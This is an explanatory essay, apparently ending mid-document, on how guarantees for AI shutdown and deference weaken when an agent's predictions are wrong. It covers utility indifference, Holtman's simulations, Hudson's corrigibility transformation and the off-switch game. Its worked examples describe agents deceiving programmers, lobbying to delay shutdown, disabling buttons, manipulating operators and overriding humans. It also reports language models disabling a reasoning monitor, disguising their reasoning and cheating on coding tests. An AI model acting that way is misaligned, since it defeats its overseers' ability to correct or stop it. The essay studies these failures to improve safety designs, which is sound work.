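# How shutdown and deference guarantees weaken when the agent's predictions are wrong

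## What shutdown guarantees promise and which forecasts they use

In AI safety, the shutdown problem is how to build artificial agents that do useful work and do not resist when people turn them off. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, still defines it this way. An agent here is a program that chooses actions to pursue a goal. Staying on helps with almost any goal, so an agent that plans well may find reasons to keep running that its makers never intended. Shutdown is the bluntest form of correction, and researchers call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction in general by the people responsible for it.

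Several designs for agents that accept shutdown or defer to people come with mathematical proofs. Most of these proofs assume that the agent accurately predicts what its actions will do, how the people around it will behave, and what it will choose later. Real agents predict less accurately, so how useful a proof is depends on what it guarantees and which forecasts it uses.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the standard arguments need substantial further assumptions to show that agents would resist shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake. This objection concerns how often agents will have a motive to resist, but an agent without that motive can still fail to stop.

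### The agent and the five desiderata

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) formulated the problem in a way that much later work builds on. Its agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, and a world model, which assigns probabilities to what will follow each possible action. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the numbers weighted by the probabilities. Saying that such an agent "believes" something means only that its world model gives it a high probability.

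The programmers start with two utility functions. One, U_N, is a first and possibly flawed attempt to write down their goals. The other, U_S, rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a single function U, and Soares and colleagues set five desiderata for it:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down once someone presses the shutdown button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
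3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to bring about a press in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors (later versions of itself, or other agents) only insofar as these obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise the agent maximises U_N.

A simple machine is easy to shut down, but Soares and colleagues point out that problems arise when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button or persuading the programmers not to use it.

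They knew of no function that met all five. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, later gave a design that does if the agent's universe meets certain conditions. He also added a sixth desideratum, that the agent should maintain the sensors and actuators that shutdown needs. Some conditions on the universe are unavoidable. In Holtman's example, no design is corrigible in a universe where an unstoppable weasel gets into the agent's computer and chews the wiring. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five desiderata across a class of decision problems in which the agent can overwrite its own rewards with higher ones. The two results appear compatible, since Holtman's proof covers only universes where the agent's best action leaves its reward function alone.

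### A model in three steps

Soares and colleagues reduce the situation to three steps. The agent takes a first action, a₁. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation, o, that shows which they did. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a₂. The agent's world model is the set of probabilities p(o ; a₁) of observing o after taking a₁.

The agent works backwards. For every pair of first action and observation it computes the second action it would then choose, written A₂(a₁, o), which is whichever a₂ makes U(a₁, o, a₂) largest. It then picks the a₁ that maximises

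Σ p(o ; a₁) · U(a₁, o, A₂(a₁, o)),

where the sum runs over all possible observations. This formula contains two forecasts. The probabilities p(o ; a₁) cover the physical world and the programmers together. The term A₂(a₁, o) is a self-prediction, the agent's forecast of its own later choice. Inside the model the self-prediction cannot fail, because one and the same calculation yields both the forecast and the choice.

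To illustrate the role of p with invented numbers, suppose normal work is worth 10 and shutting down after a press is worth 4. If the agent acts openly, it puts the chance of a press at one half and expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If it first deceives the programmers, which reduces the value of its normal work to 9, the chance of a press drops to one tenth and it expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5. So it deceives them, which violates the second desideratum. Soares and colleagues proved that, in general, the agent will give up some utility to prevent a press when shutting down is worth less than some threshold (7.75 with these numbers), and to cause a press when shutting down is worth too much. Utility indifference, their main candidate for a remedy, compensates the agent so that it expects the same utility with or without a press.

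Now suppose the agent misjudges the programmers and thinks that deceiving them would leave a 0.5 chance of a press. It then expects deception to be worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.5, which is less than the 7 it expects from acting openly, so it acts openly. With a more accurate forecast, it would deceive them.

### A stop command that goes missing

Wrong forecasts can also do harm when the agent has no bad motive. For example, an agent might maintain a company's computer network. Operators can stop it by sending a command from a control terminal through a relay, a small service that passes messages between machines. The agent's records list the relay as an old component with hardly any traffic. To make the network slightly faster, the agent reconfigures the relay to accept messages only from the machines that serve customers, without foreseeing that the stop command will pass through it. A week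 later an operator sends the command, but the relay rejects it and the agent keeps working.

This agent meets all five desiderata. It would have shut down if the command had arrived. It had no incentive to prevent or cause a press, it built no successors, and making the network faster increased U_N. Its error was in p, which assigned the observation of a press the same probability whether the agent reconfigured the relay or left it alone. In fact, reconfiguring the relay reduced that probability to zero. The three-step model cannot represent the gap between a press and the agent's observation of it because it treats the two as one event.

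Holtman's sixth desideratum comes closer to addressing the fault, as does an informal criterion in the paper by Soares and colleagues that a corrigible agent should tend to repair broken safety measures or at least report them. Both assume that the agent knows which parts of the world belong to the safety measure. The network agent would have been willing to maintain the relay but did not know it had any reason to.

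### Incentive guarantees and outcome guarantees

The network agent satisfies an incentive guarantee but violates an outcome guarantee. An incentive guarantee is a proof that the agent, by its own beliefs, has no reason to prevent or cause shutdown. An outcome guarantee is a proof that the agent actually stops when told to, or does so with a stated probability.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, observe that the formal desiderata of 2015 concern incentives, and they instead define a property of behaviour and its consequences. Part of this property is obedience, written P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 means that a human requests shutdown and S = 0 means that the system and any subagents have shut down. The "do" means that the request is set by intervention, regardless of what would otherwise have caused it. Their model separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown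 itself, so it can represent an agent that tries to stop and cannot. The network agent is not obedient in this sense, even if it is willing to shut down.

An incentive guarantee depends less on facts about the world. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives a standard definition, under which an agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if, under every optimal policy in a given model, influencing that variable would matter to the utility the agent obtains. Because the definition is relative to the model, it still correctly describes what the agent has reason to do if the model is false, but not what will happen when the agent does it.

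The best argument for incentive guarantees is that some of them hold whatever the agent believes. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) proves that a certain agent is indifferent to who or what controls the future signals from the terminal people use to change its goals or switch it off. This indifference is a property only of the agent's internal calculations, so a learning agent can have it from the start, while its predictions are still poor. Holtman contrasts this with a promise that a robot will never break a vase, which a robot still learning what its movements do cannot reliably keep.

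Other incentive guarantees depend on particular forecasts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a design that gives the agent no direct incentive to protect itself from its stop button but may give it an indirect one. The agent may find that coercing people would serve its goals, and that threats work better if it first blocks access to the button. This incentive disappears if the agent predicts that its overseers would always reach the button before it could block access, but returns if the agent comes to expect a good chance of blocking access first, even if its goals haven't changed.

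Even a perfect guarantee about an agent's incentives does not rule out side effects. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world stable if actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it, and they argue that removing an agent's incentive to influence something makes it safe only if it is stable. In one of their toy problems, a person blocks the short way to an ice-cream, and the agent's objective gives it no incentive to push the person into the river. But each step has a one-in-ten chance of being a random move, so the agent sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then deliberately takes the short way because it is clear. They also simulated a recommendation system and removed its incentive to change users' tastes. Tastes drifted more slowly but still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift,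 because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. A channel for sending stop commands is also not stable in this sense if it shares equipment with ordinary traffic.

Operators still have reason to care about more than outcomes. A strong enough lock on the button would give an outcome guarantee even for an agent that is trying to defeat it, but Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to build a system that would resist shutdown if it could. Their concern was that a smarter agent could find a way around the lock that its makers had missed.

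### Five ways to be wrong

The forecast that failed in the network was about the physical effects of an action. The agent's own search for good plans makes such errors more dangerous than random noise would be, because a plan whose harm the agent underestimates looks better than it is, so the agent is more likely to choose it. Holtman gives a deliberately far-fetched example. A factory agent incurs a penalty if anything comes within five metres of its computer. It considers painting a robot with pink polka dots and driving it up to the computer to inject false production figures. Its learning system has no record of such a robot and puts the chance of triggering the penalty at 0.027% per time step. Because of this false belief, the agent goes ahead and corrupts the software that the safety proof was about. From then on the proved incentive guarantee no longer holds, although it was supposed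 not to depend on the agent's beliefs about the world.

Errors about the human differ in kind because many arguments for deference use the human as a source of information. In the off-switch game, a model in which an agent unsure of a person's preferences may let that person decide, the agent defers because it expects the decision to be informative. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this result weakens if the human is irrational or the agent is overconfident. The network agent would make this kind of error if it received a stop command at three in the morning and took it for a typing mistake. People also misjudge agents. Carey and Everitt require the human to be vigilant, meaning that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what the human knows, continuing has a lower expected utility than stopping. The calculation uses the agent's actual past and future behaviour, not the operator's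 beliefs about it. An operator who lets a harmful agent run because they misunderstand its plans therefore fails the condition, and even an obedient agent may then do harm because nobody tells it to stop.

The agent can also be wrong about its own later choices. Some of the literature explicitly assumes that the agent predicts these choices. For example, Thorstad describes a 2024 theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley in which the agent predicts what it would choose at the next step and evaluates its present options accordingly. In practice, the later choice may come from a different calculation, made with new information or under time pressure. The network agent might know what the relay does and take it down for an hour, expecting to restore it, but then turn to another task and leave it down.

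An agent that changes itself needs to forecast what the changed agent will do. Holtman's 2019 agent can rewrite its own reward function, but it first predicts how the rewritten agent would act and scores those actions by its present reward function. It therefore normally has no incentive to make a rewrite that would change its behaviour for the worse. This protection works only if the agent predicts the change. An agent that expects new message-handling code to change nothing has no reason to avoid installing it, even if the code discards stop commands as malformed.

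Last, an agent may have correct beliefs but plan badly from them. A bounded agent, one with limited knowledge or computation, cannot search every sequence of actions. The learning agent in Holtman's 2020 design looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, and Holtman expects it to often act differently from an agent with full knowledge and no such limit. In the network case, the records might list the stop route correctly while the planner checks only the next hour of traffic, when no stop command is due.

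### Being unsure and having the wrong possibilities

Any of the first four errors can be ordinary uncertainty or something worse. Suppose the network agent assigns a 5% probability to the hypothesis that the stop command uses the relay, then finds a log entry that is twenty times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by twenty, so the probability rises to about 51%. A second, independent entry of the same strength raises it above 95%, correcting the agent's mistaken first estimate.

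A misspecified model leaves the truth out of the possibilities it considers. If the agent considers only a dedicated cable and a telephone line, it gives the relay probability zero, and multiplying that by twenty leaves it at zero. Each log entry shifts belief between the cable and the telephone line, and the agent may end up almost certain of one of them. The model can also leave out what people actually value. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that an agent built to learn what people want may ignore a shutdown command when a programming error has put the wrong sign into its representation of their preferences, and an imperfect world model could have the same effect.

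Holtman recommends that a powerful agent with an imperfect world model estimate how uncertain each prediction is and penalize actions whose outcomes are very uncertain. Otherwise, the agent has an incentive to exploit the weak parts of its model. This precaution would help the agent that gives the relay a 5% probability, but it would probably do little for the agent that has never considered the relay, because that agent would estimate its uncertainty using the same list of possibilities, which omits the relay.

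Ordinary uncertainty can also persist if the agent gets no evidence. Operators rarely send stop commands, and a week without one looks nearly the same to the agent whether or not the channel works. The agent that began at 5% and finds no log entries will stay close to 5% until somebody tests the button.

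## Compensating the agent for being shut down

An agent has a motive to resist shutdown when it expects shutdown to reduce its utility, so one remedy is to compensate it for the loss. Both the size of the loss and the compensation needed to offset it are forecasts.

### A fixed reward

Soares and colleagues begin with a constant reward, c, for shutting down after a press. Their Theorem 1 gives the threshold below which the agent pays to prevent the press. Write v_N(a) for the normal utility the agent expects after action a if nobody presses the button. Compared with an open action a*, a manipulative action a⁻ lowers this value by χ but raises the chance of no press by δ. The agent prefers to manipulate whenever

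c < v_N(a⁻) − P(no press; a*) · χ / δ.

In the earlier example, deception lowers the agent's utility by 1 and raises the chance of no press by 0.4, so the agent deceives the programmers if c is below 9 − 0.5 × 1 / 0.4 = 7.75. Theorem 2 covers the opposite case. If the agent could instead provoke the programmers, with the same loss of utility, and so raise the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.9, it would do so if c were above 10.25.

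Any reward between 7.75 and 10.25 is safe here, but the range shrinks as the agent loses less by manipulating. If it loses 0.1, the range is about 9.78 to 10.03. If it loses almost nothing, the only safe reward is 10, which is what the agent would have earned by continuing.

Holtman simulated this in a toy car factory. The agent makes ten cars per time step. Petrol cars are worth 2 each until people press a button and −2 afterwards, while electric cars are always worth 1. Without lobbying, people press the button after six steps. The agent can give up one car per step to lobby them to press it earlier or later, and it lobbies for delay. When Holtman set the value of electric cars after the press to exactly 2, the lobbying stopped. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press.

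Designers would have to set the amount of compensation before they start the agent, and that amount would have to stay correct while the agent runs. Soares and colleagues point out that if an agent starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery, it has more to lose from being shut down and so gains a reason to prevent it. If the agent's prospects collapse instead, it gains a reason to get itself shut down.

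### Letting the agent calculate its own compensation

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) proposed having the agent calculate the right amount of compensation as it operates. In the paper's motivating case, a person is ready to blow up an AI if it turns against people. If the AI values being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully, it gains nothing by seizing the detonator first.

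Soares and colleagues fit this idea into their three-step model. After a press, the agent's utility is U_S plus a correction term, f, which depends on its first action:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

The first part, v_N(a), is a bonus equal to what the agent would have expected if nobody pressed the button. The second part, v_S(a), is what it expects from shutting down, and subtracting it stops shutdown from being attractive in itself. Suppose shutting down is worth 4. If the agent acts openly, f is 10 − 4 = 6, so it expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. If it deceives the programmers, f is 9 − 4 = 5, so it expects 9 either way. The agent therefore acts openly, since deception would now lower its expected value from 10 to 9.

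Because f does not depend on the agent's second action, it cannot change which second action is best after a press, so the agent still shuts down. By Theorem 4, the expected utility of any first action is v_N(a), and the agent will not give up any expected utility to change the chance of a press. It follows (Theorem 5) that the agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it were sure that nobody would press the button. This holds even if the agent's world model puts the chance of a press at 99%, because that probability cancels out of the calculation.

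### When the compensation is off

Suppose now that the compensation misses its target by e(a), so that the agent expects to receive f(a) + e(a) after a press. Its expected utility is

P(no press; a) · v_N(a) + P(press; a) · [v_S(a) + f(a) + e(a)].

Since v_S(a) + f(a) equals v_N(a), this reduces to

v_N(a) + P(press; a) · e(a).

With e = −2, a 0.5 chance of a press lowers the agent's expected utility by 1, while a 0.2 chance lowers it by 0.4. The agent will therefore give up as much as 0.6 of normal utility to reduce the chance from 0.5 to 0.2. With e = +2, it would give up the same amount to raise the chance from 0.2 to 0.5. The fixed reward is a special case in which e(a) = c − v_N(a). With c = 4, the error is −6 for acting openly and −5 for deceiving, which gives the values of 7 and 8.5 that made deception attractive.

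What counts as an error here is a mismatch between two forecasts. Let one model supply the compensation and another do the planning. Then

e(a) = [v_N(a) in the first model − v_N(a) in the second] − [v_S(a) in the first − v_S(a) in the second].

If the two models are the same, both brackets are zero, however inaccurate the model is. An agent that overestimates the value of its normal work, at 30 instead of 10, also sets its compensation at 26 instead of 6, so it expects 30 with or without a press. However badly it misjudges the chance of a press, its incentives stay the same, because that chance is multiplied by zero. This is therefore one of the incentive guarantees that hold whatever the agent believes.

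The protection fails if the models differ. Suppose compensation is calculated by a separate module that has not been updated with the latest data. The planner estimates the value of normal work at 10, the module estimates it at 8, and both estimate the value of shutdown at 4. The module sets compensation at 4 instead of 6, so e is −2 and the agent has a reason to keep people away from the button. The same happens if the planner searches further ahead than the module and finds a better plan.

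A separate module would still be useful because people could inspect it and the agent could not quietly change it. Armstrong wanted the correction to be simple enough to check, but he doubted that people could sort the possible worlds into the groups it requires. He noted that giving that job to the AI is potentially dangerous, especially while it is improving itself and its view of the world. As a compromise, he proposed that people use a cruder version of the utility function to check that the two sides balance over broad groups of outcomes. This check would catch a consistent error of −2, but it could miss an error of −2 in half the cases and +2 in the other half.

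### An agent that neglects its own shutdown

Even with perfect compensation, an agent can have a reason to give up its ability to shut down safely. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent starts a construction project and writes the software that will control the heavy machinery. It could make the machines halt when someone presses the button, but adding this feature takes a little extra time. Suppose the feature reduces v_N from 10 to 9.99, while leaving it out reduces v_S from 4 to −1,000 because the machines would keep running after a press. Without the feature, f rises to 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, so the agent expects 10 whether or not the button is pressed. With the feature it expects 9.99, so it leaves the feature out. By Theorem 6, this happens however small the saving and however large the damage to shutdown. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia article on these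 proposals, attributes the problem to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility, which turns any loss there into an equal bonus. A self-modifying agent would therefore not bother to keep its shutdown function.

The theorem also applies to gathering information. The network agent gives a 5% probability to the hypothesis that its stop command travels through an old relay. Inspecting the relay would reduce its utility from normal work by 0.01. If the relay does carry the command, the inspection could save the whole shutdown procedure, but this benefit lies entirely in v_S, and f cancels it. The agent will therefore not inspect the relay, just as it would not give up any normal work to repair it. While it keeps improving its forecasts about normal work, because accuracy there raises its utility, its forecasts about shutdown will not improve unless it learns something by accident or the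 same facts matter for its work, so people who rely on this design have to test the stop route themselves.

Deliberately compensating the agent slightly too little restores some of its interest in what happens after a press. In one version of the car factory, Holtman multiplied the correction by 0.9. The agent then avoided building a second assembly line that could not be stopped, because some of the loss after a press now counted. It also lobbied twice for a later press, as the formula for e predicts. The same term makes an agent of this kind care both about what happens after a press and about whether the press happens.

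### Managing the news

The rule that the agent acts as if nobody will press the button has a stranger consequence. Soares and colleagues describe a coin toss worth 10 to the agent if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, or first build a small arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent watches, heads and tails remain equally likely given no press, so v_N is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Heads is then certain given no press, and v_N is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, and would accept any loss smaller than 5 to do so. All its forecasts are correct, and it knows that the coin is fair and that the arm cannot influence the coin. It still gains from building the arm because v_N is the expected value of normal work given no press, and the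 arm changes which outcomes meet that condition.

The same incentive becomes dangerous when the agent has more options. An agent that cannot reach its own shutdown button might commit to doing damage whenever it has bad luck, so that people press the button. If it learns that people tend to shut it down after events it rates as very good, it has a reason to change those people. Using a fixed probability of a press in the agent's calculation does not help. Arbital describes an agent that always treats a press as 25% likely and predicts an asteroid impact with 99% probability. It would take control of the button and commit to pressing it only if the asteroid hits, as if this reduced the chance of an impact to 25%.

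Armstrong's original proposal avoids much of this by tying the compensation to something like a quantum measurement, whose probability the agent cannot influence. But a person's decision to press a button depends on what the person sees, which the agent can affect.

### Counting only the worlds where the button breaks

Soares and colleagues thought that counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem. The agent would ask what would happen if something outside the normal course of events held the button up, rather than what tends to be true when nobody presses it. Arbital credits a proposal along these lines to Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes a physical device that implements the idea. A hidden three-sided die controls the button. With a tiny probability ε, a mechanism jams the button so that it cannot go down. With the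 same probability, a mechanism pushes the button down without anyone pressing it. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent's utility counts normal work only in worlds where the button jams and shutdown only in worlds where the mechanism pushes it down, and ignores all other worlds.

The agent now has no reason to push or shield the button, because doing either makes no difference in the worlds that count. It also has no reason to use the arm, because the coin still lands tails half the time when the button is jammed.

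The design depends on forecasts about the rare worlds where the button jams and stays up even when pushed. Suppose that people try to press the button half the time and that money matters only for the agent's normal work. Someone offers the agent a ticket that pays one dollar if a person pushes the button and it stays up. This happens half the time in the jammed worlds, so the agent will pay up to 50 cents, although the real chance is ε/2, where ε is the probability that the button jams. The agent will lose such bets almost every time, so anyone with ordinary beliefs can profit by selling it these tickets.

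The second, worse problem is that people who push a button and find it jammed will try something else, such as bombs, the page's example. That would disrupt the agent's normal work in the worlds it cares about, those where the button fails, so it has a reason to manipulate people beforehand into not fighting back. Its behaviour therefore depends on how it thinks people would react to a failed button. It leaves them alone if it wrongly expects them to give up, but a more accurate forecast leads it to interfere with their backup plan. Telling people never to use a backup would remove the incentive, but the page rejects this as brittle and unrealistic.

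The later proposal *Stop button towards a causal solution* drew a similar objection. A critic imagines the AI locking the doors to its button and explaining that the people outside want it pressed for ordinary reasons, while it cares only about wishes caused by an outside intervention.

Engineers could test some of these forecasts by jamming the shutdown button in a drill and recording what the operators do. The operators would have to believe the failure was real, since otherwise they would have no reason to try stronger measures.

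### Holtman's correction layer

Holtman first put the 2015 correction term into his simulator and found a problem that Armstrong had also foreseen. The term uses the value of normal work given that the button is not pressed. Holtman's agents predict the factory perfectly, so just before a press they often know for certain that it will happen. That value is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Holtman had the simulator treat it as zero, and the agent went back to lobbying. This correction can therefore fail because the agent's forecast is too accurate. Dropping the conditions worked better, but the calculation then replayed the agent's last action before the press. If that action made nine petrol cars, worth 2 each under one reward function and −2 under the other, the agent received an unearned bonus of 36. When lobbying was powerful enough, the agent lobbied to collect the bonus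 sooner.

His own correction adds what the agent would earn from just after the press onward if it kept its normal reward function, and subtracts what it would earn over the same period under the shutdown reward function. With this correction, the agent did not lobby at any of the five levels of lobbying power he compared. A single action moved the press by a fifth of a step at the lowest level and by five steps at the highest.

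Holtman also simulated the arm, using a gamble that yields twenty cars if the agent wins, and no cars and a press of the shutdown button if it loses. The agent with the 2015 term took the gamble even at a 30% chance of winning. The agent with the new correction considered only the odds and gambled when its chance of winning was above 50%. It still built the arm when it gambled, because the arm came with the gamble and required no extra resources. He proposes making such an arm require many resources to build.

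A small incentive can change an indifferent agent's behavior. In another run, pressing or disabling the button multiplied car production in that step by a factor close to 1. The agent left the button alone when the factor was 0.99, but pressed or disabled it when the factor was 1.01. A learning agent that wrongly expects a 1% gain from disabling its button would presumably disable it, so designers need a penalty for tampering large enough to outweigh the agent's likely errors.

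To deal with the neglect in Theorem 6, Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 in any state where the expected reward from shutdown falls below a minimum. In one simulation, a process was going to destroy the factory's ability to make electric cars, which the agent would need after a button press. Stopping the process meant giving up one car, and the agent did so only when the penalty was in place. The remedy relies on the forecast of v_S, which the plain design gives the agent no reason to improve. An agent that wrongly thinks its stop route is sound expects no penalty. A learning agent might avoid an inspection, since finding a fault would push its estimate below the minimum and trigger the penalty. The penalty also protects only what the shutdown reward measures. Holtman's shutdown reward counts finished cars, so the penalty does nothing about an unstoppable assembly line that makes only engines.

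Using one model for everything is not quite enough to keep e at zero. To calculate the shutdown value it subtracts, the agent imagines a version of itself that runs on the shutdown reward function alone, but after a real press it runs on the combined function. The agent could build a device that slows down the production of electric cars if it detects the shutdown function in the agent's computer. The device would go off only in the imagined branch, which would lower the amount subtracted and overcompensate the agent for being pressed. In the simulation, the agent built the device and lobbied for an earlier press. Shielding the computer would make a working detector impossible, but Holtman notes that an agent with a flawed physics model could build one that it wrongly believes works, and that this belief would be enough to lower the amount subtracted. His improved correction keeps the combined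 function in the imagined computer, so the device has nothing to detect.

The simulated agents predict with an exact copy of the factory's physics, so these runs do not test the layer on an agent that is wrong about the world. For learning agents, Holtman relies on his proof, which requires a consistent model at each moment, but not necessarily an accurate one.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

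Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, avoids balancing two outcomes against each other. The agent first gets the option of refusing, at no cost, any update that arrives through an approved channel. Shutdown counts as an update. Every action now has two versions, a₀, which refuses updates, and a₁, which accepts them. The agent's reward for either version is

Q(a₀) + δ if it accepts, and Q(a₀) if it refuses.

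Here Q(a₀) is the total future reward the agent predicts under its original goal if it takes the action and refuses all updates, and δ is a small bonus. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses, before anything happens, and gives no weight to later rewards.

In Hudson's example, an agent on a grid must cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request, but it can first detour to a button that disables such requests. Suppose the direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses requests and 3 if it accepts them, and the detour is worth 9. The original agent goes straight ahead and refuses. If designers remove the option of refusing, it takes the detour. Under the transformation with δ = 0.5, going straight ahead and accepting earns 10.5 and the detour earns at most 9.5, so the agent goes straight ahead and accepts. Hudson proves that the transformation works for any goal that does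 not include its own preservation, and that it does not reduce performance before the first update request. The performance result assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions and not to its goal.

Even an agent that predicts badly will accept a shutdown request, because the same prediction appears on both sides of the comparison and accepting always beats refusing by δ. But whether it leaves the disabling button alone depends on its predictions. If it underrates the direct route or overrates the detour by more than 1, it will disable the requests, though it will still accept any that arrive. The result also requires the agent to predict that refusing carries no penalty, as in Hudson's argument. If the agent expects people to respond to a refusal by cutting the power, the direct route may be worth only 4 when it refuses, and the agent will then prefer the detour, as in the problem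 of the jammed button.

The trained agent never refuses, so it is unclear what could correct its prediction of what would happen if it did. Ordinary experience provides some of the evidence. When no update arrives, accepting and refusing lead to the same results, so each such step improves both estimates. The agent lacks evidence about refusing when an update does arrive. Hudson suggests that during training a choice to accept should take effect only some of the time, which produces real refusals to learn from. To check the prediction after deployment, operators would have to do something similar and ignore a random share of the agent's acceptances. If the shutdown order is genuine, an agent that someone wanted to stop would keep running. Dummy orders are safer, but they only show what happens when nobody minds the refusal. Both kinds of evidence also become outdated as the agent moves into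 new situations.

In Hudson's first experiment, agents crossed a grid with two tiles that each triggered a shutdown signal 90% of the time. One tile's signal came through an approved channel and the other's did not, and each signal had its own button to disable it. Hudson trained each design 64 times. With both tiles active, the transformed agents accepted the approved shutdown in 89% of runs, about as often as the signal came. Standard agents accepted it in 6%. Agents that could not refuse disabled the approved signal in 63% of runs and never accepted a shutdown. Before the main training, every agent had practised on 512 episodes in which it always refused shutdown. The transformed agents therefore had direct evidence about refusing, in the same small world where Hudson tested them.

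In the second experiment, agents collected fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision led to an update that made them stop picking it. Transformed agents accepted updates 95% to 98% of the time, depending on how much fruit there was, while standard agents accepted them about 5% of the time. Agents given a large reward for being updated also had a high acceptance rate, but they often passed over ripe fruit next to them to go and get updated.

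Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. The models had to write code for tests they could pass only by cheating, and they knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When they knew they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal instead, they disabled it in 1% of cases, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated on about 92% of the tasks. The models were following a description of the goal in their prompt, and the experiment did not train or score a prediction of what would happen if they refused.

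## Deferring because the human may know better

With compensation, the agent loses nothing when the button is pressed. Another approach gives the agent a reason to want the human's decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what it is. If the human does know, their pressing the off switch is evidence that the robot was about to do something bad, so the robot gains by leaving the switch enabled.

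### The value of waiting

The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act without consulting the human, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

A rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and presses the switch if it is negative. Waiting therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger. This is never less than U and never less than 0, so the same holds for the averages:

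E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats an example from Stuart Russell, who co-invented the off-switch game. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, so booking outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

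Even if Rob's range for U were badly wrong, asking would still look at least as good to it as booking, so the incentive guarantee survives any error about U. But the guarantee depends on how the robot models the human. If the robot treats a press as a random event, like a lightning strike, waiting gives it some chance of acting and some chance of being switched off, which is never better than choosing the better of those two outcomes. The argument also assumes that the robot is already trying to maximise the human's utility, and Hudson points out that building such an agent is a difficult open problem.

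### When the human can make mistakes

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability r, by the agent's beliefs, and −10 otherwise. Let r be at least 0.5, so that acting is no worse than switching off. The agent also believes that the human makes the wrong decision with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. If the agent waits, the action goes ahead when it is good and the human is right, or when it is bad and the human is wrong. Waiting is therefore worth

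10 · r(1 − q) − 10 · (1 − r)q = 10(r − q),

while acting is worth 10r − 10(1 − r) = 10(2r − 1). Waiting is at least as good only if q ≤ 1 − r. Since 1 − r is the probability that acting would be a mistake, the agent defers only if it thinks that the human errs no more often than it does.

Now suppose an agent is wrong 40% of the time but believes it is wrong only 5% of the time. The human is wrong 10% of the time, and the agent knows this.

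| | By the agent's beliefs (r = 0.95) | In fact (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of acting | 9 | 2 |
| Value of waiting | 8.5 | 5 |
| Share of stop commands that are mistakes | 68% | 14% |

The agent overrides the human and loses 3 on average each time. It is right about the human and wrong only about itself.

Experience might not correct this. Suppose designers force the agent to wait for the human's decision. It expects the human to stop 14% of its proposals, but the human stops 42%. The agent could conclude that it errs more often than it thought. But if it is sure that its own error rate is 5%, it will conclude instead that the human errs 41% of the time, which would produce the same number of stops. To tell which explanation is right, the agent has to learn how some of the actions would have turned out.

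Designers can't solve the problem by making the agent as uncertain as possible. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from.

Stakes matter too. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derive the values of acting and waiting for any beliefs about the action and the human. From their analysis it follows that waiting is at least as good as acting when

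P(bad) · P(stop | bad) · average loss ≥ P(good) · P(stop | good) · average gain.

The left side is the harm the human prevents, and the right side is the benefit lost when the human stops a good action. In the example, the overconfident agent would defer if the harm from a bad outcome were about 21 instead of 10. The agent has a reason to override only if it expects the human to stop good actions often enough. A human who errs only by approving bad actions gives it no such reason, because the agent would have taken those actions anyway if it acted alone.

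### Answers that mislead

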